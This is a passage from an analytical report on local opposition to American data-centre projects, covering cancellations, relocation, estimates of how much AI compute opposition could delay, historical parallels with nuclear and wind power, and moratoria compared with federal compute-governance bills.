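The largest blocked project, Tract's plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked total. Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning, and in August it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. In Indiana, Provident Realty Advisors withdrew a $1.3 billion proposal from Chesterton in June 2024 and turned to nearby Burns Harbor, where it met the same opposition and withdrew again in October. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox dropped a plan for up to 195,000 square feet. Three months later it proposed a 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from homes and on land that did not need rezoning.

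Those three projects account for nearly nine-tenths of the blocked total by value. Some of their planned capacity may not have survived: by March 2025 Provident had no new proposal on file, and DC Blox still needed approval for a building a third of the original size. The $18 billion total therefore counts projects that lost their sites, and the largest of them may have mostly moved elsewhere.

The developer Diode Ventures lost or gave up three sites in less than two years. In October 2024 the city of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from its zoning code, ending Diode's $1.5 billion plan there. In August 2025 the company dropped a 515-acre campus in Charles City, Virginia, after opposition that The Real Deal's *Community opposition kills Diode’s 500-acre Virginia data center plan* (2025) describes as fierce. In July 2026 it withdrew from Henderson County in East Texas, saying it could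 not comply with Governor Abbott's development standards (Texas Tribune, 2026). There is no evidence that the Virginia or Texas campus was meant to replace the one in Missouri, and a developer may pursue several sites at once. Still, a developer that tries another site may not get to build there either. The Texas case also shows that conditions can have the same effect as a refusal if a developer cannot meet them.

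#### Apex, North Carolina

The plan near Apex, a suburb of Raleigh, is hard to classify. Natelli Investments proposed six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on roughly 190 acres beside the Shearon Harris nuclear plant. Rogelberg gives the capacity as 250 megawatts, and WUNC's *Proposed data center in Wake County is withdrawing its application* (2026) gives it as 300. Opposition began as soon as the developer requested rezoning in autumn 2025, and a petition against the project collected more than 5,000 signatures, according to Bisnow's *Apex Data Center Scrapped*.

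On 5 March 2026 Natelli withdrew its applications for annexation and rezoning. In a statement published by INDY Week, Natelli said that the town was still considering the zoning changes a data centre would need, and that the company would decide what to do if the town approved them. It did not mention the opposition. Apex's mayor pro tem, Terry Mahaffey, suggested in ABC11's *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now* (2026) that the developer's timetable had been too aggressive for the town's process. Iceotope reports that the council unanimously adopted a one-year moratorium.

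Under Data Center Watch's definition, this project is blocked if opposition prompted the withdrawal, and it would become delayed if Natelli came back. By Miklian's standard, nobody can call it permanently prevented yet. Even a full history of the site would not show what happened to the compute, because Natelli is a development firm, and any AI company that might have rented the campus could rent from a different developer in another state.

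#### Moves that only look like displacement

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a warning about reading displacement off a map. It already had data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, where residents were campaigning over air pollution, when it announced a $20 billion investment across the state line in DeSoto County, Mississippi. That looks like a company fleeing its critics. But the announcement from the Mississippi governor's office describes the site as the third in greater Memphis and as an addition to xAI's computing power there. No refusal in Memphis is known to have caused the move, so this seems to be expansion. The company may have preferred Mississippi partly to avoid further trouble in Tennessee, but only its own records of how it chose the site could settle that.

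Some projects go ahead at the planned site despite local refusal. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents had voted against it.

Neighbouring towns are also making it harder for developers to move projects nearby. Data Center Watch reports that Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centres for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion one in Hermantown, just across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers had approached nearby communities, although none had applied to build in Harpersville itself. If enough towns around a refused site adopt such pauses, a developer has to look much farther away, where the grid or fibre connections may be worse.

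### Approval with conditions

Compromises get less attention than cancellations, partly because a project approved on conditions eventually drops off lists of blocked and delayed projects. Conditions can matter a great deal to neighbours while barely affecting the amount of compute. San Angelo, Texas, requires closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, and limits how much water a data centre can take in each year. A campus that meets those rules can hold about as many chips as one that does not.

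Other conditions reduce capacity directly, as with DC Blox's smaller building in Henrico County. A council can get a similar result by capping a site's power draw.

Better engineering does not guarantee approval. A blog post by Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, lists two projects that were stopped. A moratorium in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, stopped a 54,000-square-foot proposal with closed-loop cooling, and a project in North Tonawanda, New York, was stopped largely because of noise. Iceotope would presumably prefer to report that good cooling wins councils over, which makes the observation more credible. Its broader claim that the refused investment "relocates" is less well supported, because the post relies on forecasts of company spending and does not trace any refused project to a new site.

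### Counting the capacity lost

For compute, the sum is simple to write down:

**net capacity lost = capacity refused − capacity rebuilt elsewhere**

Delay needs a separate column, because a data centre that opens two years late still gets built but provides no compute during those two years. Delay can be measured in megawatt-years, the capacity in megawatts multiplied by the delay in years. The examples below are invented, and all start from a plan for 250 megawatts.

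| What happens | Refused (MW) | Rebuilt elsewhere (MW) | Net loss (MW) | Delay (MW-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gives up and nobody replaces the capacity | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| The same capacity opens in another state two years late | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| The council approves 150 megawatts on the site, one year late | 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| The plan had no customer and would have failed anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

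The last row is there because an announced project might not have been built even without opposition. Only capacity that someone would otherwise have built should count as refused. Texas got few replies from companies in its grid queue, which suggests that a good deal of announced capacity is speculative. Likewise, the term for rebuilding should count only capacity that replaces what was refused. If Tract had always intended to build near Buckeye's airport as well as on its original site, the second project is not a replacement.

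Megawatts are a better unit than dollars for this purpose, which is a reason to prefer Heatmap Pro's figure to the better-known ones. It put the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 at 4.7 gigawatts or more. That estimate covers only refused capacity and presumably still includes speculative plans. Working out how much of the capacity was built elsewhere would require tracing each project's intended customer, whose name an NDA may conceal, to wherever it went next.

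## Could local opposition limit the growth of computing power?

Gizmodo compares the 4.7 gigawatts of projects that developers cancelled in 2025 with the much larger 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects American data centres to need by 2035. Cancellations have risen sharply since 2025, and some observers think local opposition could hold back the whole industry. In February, Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) called it the one thing that could slow the boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*, argues that a thousand local objections, each reasonable by itself, add up to a national constraint.

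For local opposition to act as a de facto check on AI, five premises have to hold:

1. Refusals reach a large share of the capacity that companies plan to build.
2. Developers do not soon build that capacity somewhere else.
3. Building depends mainly on permission, and less on power, chips or money.
4. State and federal governments do not overrule the refusals.
5. The lost capacity matters to the most advanced AI, and not only to ordinary cloud services.

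If any of these is plainly false, total compute for advanced AI ends up about the same as it would have been without local opposition. But each could be partly true, in which case opposition slows the growth of compute without stopping it. That weaker claim is much easier to defend, so most of the disagreement is about how large the slowdown would be.

### How much planned capacity refusals reach

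Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that by early October developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Roughly $1 trillion of investment faces serious opposition, and about half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026 were cancelled. Only about 60% of projects disclose their cost, so the real sum is probably higher.

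Relae counted 16 projects stopped by opposition from July to September, half of Heatmap's figure. McLaren reports that local governments formally denied seven of them and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Most of these cancellations were therefore refusals by local governments, not cases of developers using protest as an excuse to leave.

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) maps 539 planned American data centres and 181 under construction. Heatmap's *America's AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026) counts at least 107 cancellations by mid-October. These counts suggest that very roughly one project in eight was cancelled. However, they come from different firms, and Heatmap may have widened its definition, since it now gives 108 cancellations for 2025 but first reported 25.

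The share of real projects is probably lower, because many announced projects were never likely to be built. Analysts told the Financial Times that only 35% of planned data centres are "credible". *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that 311 of the 410 gigawatts of large projects asking to join the Texas grid in April were phantom demand. It was published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites through public filings and satellite images. It argues that most cancellations happen early, before a project has equipment on order or an agreement to connect to the grid.

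Knuhtsen and colleagues also dispute the claim, which goes back to Sightline Climate, that half of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. Sightline counted about 12 gigawatts due in the United States, with only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that two companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the largest technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build for tenants. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and gains by discrediting its rivals, but its customers would notice if the forecast were badly wrong.

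Many moratoria also cover places where developers had planned little or nothing. Miklian found that more than half of the counties that adopted one had no recorded project. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature voted for a statewide pause, and SemiAnalysis knew of only early-stage projects in four Indiana counties that adopted moratoria.

None of this shows what will happen later in the decade. Developers can take more than four years from buying land to opening a data centre, so a refusal in 2026 would mostly remove capacity due in 2028 or later. Davis and Olson cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it already at an advanced stage of construction. One would therefore expect a stable forecast for 2026 and 2027 even if the refusals of 2026 reduce capacity later. A refusal by a county with no project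 today could also remove a site that would have been a developer's second choice in 2028.

#### Why project totals cannot be compared with a year's spending

According to Fortune's reporting in October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, up from the $413 billion that Quartz (2026) gives for the same four companies in 2025. Heatmap puts its figure of $260 billion in cancellations next to more than $800 billion of spending by the largest technology companies, which makes it look as if opponents had stopped nearly a third of the build-out.

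In May, Fortune made a similar comparison and concluded that blocked projects equalled between 8% and 20% of a year's capital spending. Those percentages match Data Center Watch's totals of $64 billion and $156 billion divided by the $785 billion that the ratings agency Moody's expected six large companies to spend in 2026.

The division compares announced values, which cover years of planned spending, with capital spending, which is what companies pay out in one year. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, has a stated value of $165 billion. By this method, its delay would count as more than a fifth of the four companies' spending for 2026, although none of the four is building it and most of the money would not be due for years.

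If the cancelled $260 billion would have been spent evenly over five years, the yearly loss would be $52 billion, or 6.5% of $800 billion. Five years is an assumption, and a large campus could take ten. The 6.5% figure is too high, since some of those projects would have failed anyway and companies will spend some of the money at other sites. The spending figures cover the whole world and include things like Amazon's warehouses.

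A better comparison would be between the value of cancelled projects and the value of all projects proposed in the same period, or between the megawatts due in a given year that were lost and all the megawatts due that year. Comparing the 4.7 gigawatts cancelled in 2025 with demand in 2035 has the opposite problem, because it sets one year of cancellations against the total capacity needed a decade later.

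### Ways round a local refusal

Both Depp, who opposes moratoria, and the AI Now Institute, which supports them, expect developers to look elsewhere when a town rejects a project. Large companies prepare for this by holding land in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues add that developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a public defeat, and then move to a friendlier jurisdiction or return with a new design.

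Moving to a friendlier county helps a developer only if the new site can get enough electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state can have surplus power and still be unable to serve a large campus at a particular point on its grid. Transmission lines, transformers and the behaviour of nearby equipment limit what can connect there. The delay from a refusal therefore depends on how ready the second site is. A company that already has land and power in another county may lose a few months, while one that has to queue for a new connection may lose most of a decade. Neighbouring towns may adopt their own pauses in the meantime.

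Developers can also try to win local support. A poll by the advocacy group GoodPower, reported by Heatmap, found that a binding promise to protect local electricity rates raised support for a data centre by as much as 14 percentage points. That would not create a majority in a town where three-quarters of voters are opposed, but it could sway a divided council.

Companies could build abroad instead, but other countries would need years to absorb a large part of the American build-out. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that when Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Middle East's capacity should grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years, but that increase is less than a twentieth of what the United States may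 add in 2027 alone. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites Epoch AI data that put 74.5% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of its large groups of AI chips) in the United States and 14.1% in China. American export rules would also limit where the chips could go, and some of the other countries have moratoria too, as Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*.

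On-site power avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires new permits, which give opponents more opportunities to object. Project Jupiter is the clearest case. Its backers planned two gas-fired power plants and asked for a nitrogen oxide limit of just under 250 tons a year for each. Stricter rules apply at 250 tons. The state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It received about 7,155 comments, postponed its decision and ordered a public hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

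The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused to let it cross state land, and federal staff objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. In May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. They attribute the delay to permit applications that came too close to the legal threshold, the need for a pipeline, and organised local opposition that slowed every step. Opponents were therefore only partly responsible for the delay. Its length is also uncertain, since Oracle is keeping to its own schedule and Epoch AI still projects that the campus will be complete in 2028.

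Putting up temporary or prefabricated buildings, or reusing existing ones, saves construction time. Meta has housed AI chips in large tents, and xAI set up its first Memphis data centre in an existing warehouse. Morgan Stanley also recommends converting former Bitcoin-mining sites, which already have power. All of these still need suitably zoned land, and the air pollution from on-site generation in Memphis led to a campaign against it.

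Companies can also get more out of the chips they have. Chips that serve users have quiet hours, which a company could fill with other work. Better methods help even more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. But researchers would have made most of this progress whether or not towns refused data centres, so only the extra progress that scarcity prompts offsets a refusal.

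These alternatives make a permanent loss of capacity unlikely, but they take extra time. Helen Kou of BloombergNEF told Latitude Media that delays from local opposition were cancelling out the time developers had saved through new power arrangements.

### Permission compared with power, chips and money

Local opposition reduces computing power only where everything else a data centre needs is already in place, or would be by the time the dispute ends. If a developer has bought land but must wait six years for a grid connection, a one-year moratorium during that wait does not delay the project. But if the power is ready and the council refuses to rezone the land, the developer loses the whole project.

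Developers often lack the power they need for new data centres. Morgan Stanley projects that American data centres will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028 unless developers find quicker sources. It reports waits of five to seven years for a power connection in some regions, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. By comparison, Davis and Olson report that New York's statewide pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt.

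A shortage of chips can also limit computing power. In May, Moody's called the semiconductor shortage a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition, with memory prices rising steeply. When chips are scarce, refusing a building may not reduce total compute, because the chips meant for it go into another building. Refusals would reduce total compute if finished chips sat in storage for lack of powered buildings, or if companies expected this and ordered fewer chips.

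In August 2026, a case study of Anthropic's build-out in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Borrowing then became much harder. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. According to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of the Financial Times' reporting, Anthropic could cancel a $45 billion contract if the developer Nscale fails to raise the money for a site in West Virginia or misses its deadline. Financing problems could therefore threaten this project even though the state bars its local governments from restricting data centres.

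However, opposition also affects finance, because a lender who thinks that a council may refuse a project, or that voters may replace the council, will charge more or decline to lend. Morgan Stanley now tells investors to assess political backlash in the same way as land, power or labour. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists permit delays alongside shortages of equipment and labour.

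Local permission looks like one constraint among several, and at most sites it is probably not yet the tightest. It could become more important as developers solve their other problems. For example, developers who build their own gas plants instead of relying on the grid avoid a problem that residents have little say in, but residents can contest the plants at a hearing. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, which reflects the industry's point of view, describes the backlash as regional and manageable but recommends that developers treat it as a core risk in choosing sites.

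### Whether higher governments step in

No higher level of government has overruled local refusals on a large scale, and the state pauses of 2026 added further restrictions. In its main forecast, Morgan Stanley expects the federal government to impose no national moratorium and to support the build-out through permitting reform, energy policy and industrial incentives, none of which override local zoning.

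Opponents have also gained support among national politicians. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, had endorsed a federal moratorium, though most congressional Democrats had not. The Democrats take control of the House in January. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the industry was less worried about New York than about the precedent, since developers now have to assume that any state could pause permits.

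This premise therefore holds for now, but it is less secure than it looks. Local refusals have caused the largest companies little trouble so far, so the companies have had limited reason to use their political influence to seek preemption. If refusals began to leave chips idle, Congress and state legislatures would face much more pressure to override them.

### Advanced AI and ordinary cloud services

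Asterisk estimates that AI made up about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, though its share is growing. Some of the data centres that were refused would therefore have hosted websites, company records or video. However, opponents are more likely to stop large AI campuses because, according to Morgan Stanley, opposition rises faster than a project's size. Sites run by Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent space to many customers, average 5 to 10 megawatts, well below the thresholds in most new laws.

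The largest AI sites are enormous by comparison. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. About 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Capacity in November 2026 (MW) | Planned capacity (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | under 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
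| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | under 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the third largest in operation, at 824 megawatts, or about the average electricity use of the city of San Diego.

Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, so a new zoning rule is unlikely to stop any of these five. Opponents can still challenge their air permits, pipelines and water use, as in New Mexico. The next group of sites is more vulnerable to local opposition. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. For that growth to continue, the record sites of 2029 and 2030 will need approvals that nobody has yet granted, and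 they will be the kind of project that attracts the most opposition.

Losing a large site would not necessarily slow the development of the most advanced AI, because its developers can rent computing power from other companies. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. When compute is scarce, a leading AI company can usually outbid smaller customers, so a shortage might first raise the price of cloud services for everyone else. A leading company could also use more of its chips to train new models and fewer to serve users, but it would lose revenue and could only do this for a limited time.

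Site size might matter more for some kinds of training, since a single very large site makes it easier to train one model on many chips at once. Morgan Stanley advises keeping projects below regulatory thresholds, such as the 50 megawatts in New York's order. That works well for a company that serves customers from many small buildings, but it would work less well for one that wants 2,000 megawatts in one place.

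### What a delay does to total compute

A simple formula shows how far refusals could reduce the total. Suppose compute would grow by a factor *g* every year. A share *f* of it runs *T* years late, and the rest arrives on time. At any moment the late share is only as large as it would otherwise have been *T* years earlier, so it has shrunk by a factor of *g* to the power *T*. Adding the two parts gives the total as a fraction of what it would have been:

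**1 − *f* (1 − *g*^−*T*)**

With *g* = 3, *f* = 10% and *T* = 0.5, the delay reduces total compute by 0.1 × (1 − 3^−0.5) = 0.1 × 0.42, or about 4%. Compute that triples every year grows by 4% in about two weeks, so the delay sets the total back by about two weeks. The table gives this and other examples, which are illustrations, not forecasts, and all assume that compute triples each year.

| Share affected (*f*) | Delay (*T*) | Compute lost | Setback |
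|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 4% | 2 weeks |
| 5% | 2 years | 4% | 2 weeks |
| 10% | never rebuilt | 10% | 5 weeks |
| 25% | 1 year | 17% | 2 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 44% | 6 months |

The tripling figure is rounded down. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of about 3.3 a year.

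Local opposition can't reduce total compute by more than the share it affects, even if nobody rebuilds that share. Total compute also always falls behind by less than the average delay. If half of all compute is two years late, the average delay is one year, but the total falls only about six months behind. Local opposition would therefore have to affect a large part of the build-out for a long time to set compute back by a year.

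The second row is close to the known cases. New York's pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt, and Project Jupiter would have 1.75 gigawatts. Together they are about 5% of the 50 gigawatts that the industry may add in 2027. If all of that capacity was due in 2027, and opposition caused the whole of a two-year delay, the setback would be around two weeks. This estimate leaves out the Texas audit, which is adding months to an unknown number of projects, and the many smaller refusals that no one has traced.

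The formula simplifies in ways that partly offset each other. A building that opens late will probably contain newer and better chips than originally planned, so the true loss may be smaller. Delays hold up buildings and power, and power capacity at the largest sites grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, more slowly than compute. Using that figure reduces the losses in the first and last rows to about 3% and 41%. On the other hand, the affected share, *f*, may rise every year, which would increase the setback. Miquel Vila, who leads Data Center Watch, told S&P Global that opposition would probably grow for as long as the expansion does.

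### Nuclear power and wind farms

Two earlier American industries faced strong local opposition as they tried to expand, but neither case shows clearly how much the opposition mattered.

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and cancelled nearly half of them, including every one they ordered from 1975 to 1978. People often blame the Three Mile Island accident, but it happened in 1979, after orders had stopped. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and much more slowly after that, so utilities no longer needed the plants. High interest rates and rising construction costs also made the plants more expensive. A 1983 study by the Energy Information Administration found that the main reasons for the cancellations were slower growth in demand and financial difficulties.

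Opponents delayed some plants and made them more expensive through the hearings and lawsuits that Kitschelt described, and they pressed for the stricter safety rules that raised costs. No one has a reliable figure for their share of the slowdown, partly because their influence is hard to separate from that of the accidents and regulators. Most accounts rank opposition behind demand and cost as a cause.

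In a few places local refusal was decisive. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1987 the federal regulator got round such refusals by changing its rules so that a utility could write the emergency plan itself. The change came too late for Shoreham, but Seabrook received its licence in 1990.

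Data centres are in a very different position from nuclear plants in the 1970s, because demand for compute is still rising quickly. If demand fell or lenders lost confidence, developers would have less reason to keep fighting a hostile county, and hearings might end many projects that would have survived in a better year. Opponents would then get credit for cancellations whose causes were mainly financial.

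Wind power is the closer comparison, since it involves many medium-sized projects and county zoning boards. Stokes, Franzblau, Lovering and Miljanich (2023), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Wind Energy Opposition in North America*, examined wind projects from 2000 to 2016. About one project in ten met significant opposition in the early 2000s, and closer to one in four did by 2016. The median American protest had 23 people. Over the same years, American wind capacity grew from about 2.5 gigawatts to more than 80, so opposition and construction rose together, as they have with data centres.

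Stokes and colleagues' figure of one in four measures how often opposition occurred, not how much capacity it prevented. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey of wind and solar developers, published in 2024, comes closer to measuring that. Developers said that about a third of their applications for sites over the previous five years had been cancelled and about half had run at least six months late. They named local ordinances, grid connections and community opposition as the leading causes. Two of those causes are local, though developers may prefer to blame neighbours rather than their own planning. The cancellation rate also isn't the share of the industry's growth that was lost, because developers apply for more sites than they expect to build.

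New wind installations fell from about 17 gigawatts in 2020 to about 6 in 2023, but expiring tax credits, higher costs and a lack of transmission lines also held the industry back. Wind farms need strong wind, so a ban in a windy county removes a site that may be hard to replace. Data centres can be built in more places, but the largest need a gigawatt or more of power at a single site, and few counties can supply that.

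## Local restrictions as compute governance: the cases for and against

A shortage of sites could slow AI by a few weeks or months without giving anyone control over its development. Restricting sites only reduces the amount of compute, while governance also means deciding who may use compute and on what terms, checking that they comply, and changing the rules as the technology changes. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a paper on the environmental costs of AI, argues that when electricity or water is scarce, facilities should stop treating all computing work as equally necessary. A county that refuses a data centre leaves that choice to the company, which decides whether to cut back on training models, serving customers or renting chips to a university.

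### A moratorium compared with a rule on training

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is a good example of a compute-governance rule. According to Biometric Update, the bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). The developer would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers it learns in training).

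The leading AI chip of early 2024 could do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A cluster of 20,000 such chips, which needs about 25 megawatts before cooling, could do 2 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would take nearly five months. A building just over the 20-megawatt line in Birmingham's moratorium could therefore produce a model that the bill covers, or spend the same five months on thousands of small jobs that it doesn't cover.

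| | Local moratorium | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Buildings, usually above a certain size or power draw | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Who decides | A council, county board or local electorate | Congress and the Energy Department |
| What it reveals | At most a site's location, size, power and water use | Code, training data, weights and design |
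| How to adjust it | Another local vote | A proposal from the energy secretary, then a joint resolution of Congress |
| Reach | The town or county boundary | Developers under American law, wherever their chips are |

The moratorium is easier to change, since a council can extend or narrow it at its next meeting. But a council can adjust only the size, area and length of the pause, because its records contain no information on what AI systems can do. Both thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need an eighth as many in two years. Power limits weaken because newer chips do more work per megawatt. Epoch AI's growth rates for the largest sites imply that a new 20-megawatt building holds about 40% more compute than one built a year earlier.

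The main advantage of moratoria is that they are already in place. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. States have gone further than Congress. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California and New York have laws on the most advanced models that cover safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents. These laws are much closer to compute governance than anything a town has adopted.

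### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

One proposal is an attempt to combine the two approaches. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents it as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. The bill's findings fit that description, since most of the sixteen statements and facts they list are warnings from technology executives and researchers, and only one concerns a data centre.

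The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres, with no exception for projects already under way. It does not define "upgrading", which could cover replacing old chips. No local moratorium in this dispute goes that far. The bill defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. The term also covers any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Two eight-chip servers from 2024 would draw 20 kilowatts.

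The halt would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to check that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, including through policies that prevent job losses;
- any AI data centre built or upgraded afterwards creates union jobs, receives no subsidy, and does not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
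- the communities affected can approve or reject each project.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The conditions would not bind later Congresses, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them, so they are better read as the sponsors' opening demands.

The bill also requires quarterly public reports on each AI data centre, covering water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages, financing and agreements with governments. The energy secretary could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The bill begins with warnings about human extinction, but the reports would mostly contain information that a zoning board wants, and they would not have to include how many chips a site holds, who uses them or what models they train.

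Finally, the bill would ban exports of chips and computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws, to stop companies from moving the build-out abroad. Few countries, if any, would qualify to receive them.

The House version had nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

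### The case for blocking buildings

Most people have no influence over AI companies, and little over a federal government that wants AI to advance quickly. But a company that needs land rezoned must ask a public body. The organiser Astra Taylor and Saul Levin built an argument on this in The Guardian in May 2026. Taylor repeated it in the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, saying that democratic control of AI requires leverage and that data centres are local chokepoints where ordinary people can apply it. She hopes the pressure will lead to AI regulation, a jobs guarantee and cleaner energy.

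Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) makes the same case, treating a moratorium as a means of forcing democratic control over AI, not as the goal. In *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, Ruddock (2025) adds that even a short pause gives a community time to write lasting rules on power, water and pollution.

The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* extends the argument to the whole country. In the institute's view, towns acting alone cannot protect themselves, because a project they refuse can move next door and still raise their electricity bills. It therefore wants a temporary federal halt while local and state governments write protections, with a clause that stops federal agencies from overriding those protections.

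Opponents have won concessions, such as Oracle's switch to fuel cells in New Mexico, but these address complaints about bills and pollution. No company appears to have accepted a rule on AI itself in return for a permit.

One reason may be that nobody can offer that trade. Unlike a union, which can call off a strike once the employer agrees to its terms, no organisation can call off the 603 local restrictions that Miklian counted. A company that accepted federal safety tests would still face the same zoning boards. The Sanders bill would solve this by attaching a single national halt to a single list of demands, and a state could do something similar on a smaller scale. Local restrictions can still put indirect pressure on Congress by showing that voters care, but members could satisfy many of those voters with a law on electricity bills.

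### The case against a pause

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk that halting construction is a roundabout way to make AI safer. It restricts buildings to limit compute and thereby what AI can do, and each step can fail. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because weapons need rare materials. Data centres need land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and only the most advanced chips are comparably hard to get. Purser wants Congress to act on the technology directly, without stopping construction, by funding an institute that must test the most advanced models, tightening controls on chip exports and protecting whistleblowers.

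Some people who want to slow AI because they fear it also oppose the Sanders bill. They argue that even a year-long halt might delay the most advanced systems by only a few months, because companies would keep using the data centres they have and put more money into research and power supply. They would prefer an international treaty that inspectors could verify by monitoring compute. They also worry that a campaign linked to the left, and to complaints about water that they consider exaggerated, would make such a treaty harder to win.

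Brookings says a pause can give a community time but solves little by itself. Estimates of data centres' effects vary greatly because researchers lack the companies' own data, and a pause does not make those data available unless officials demand them.

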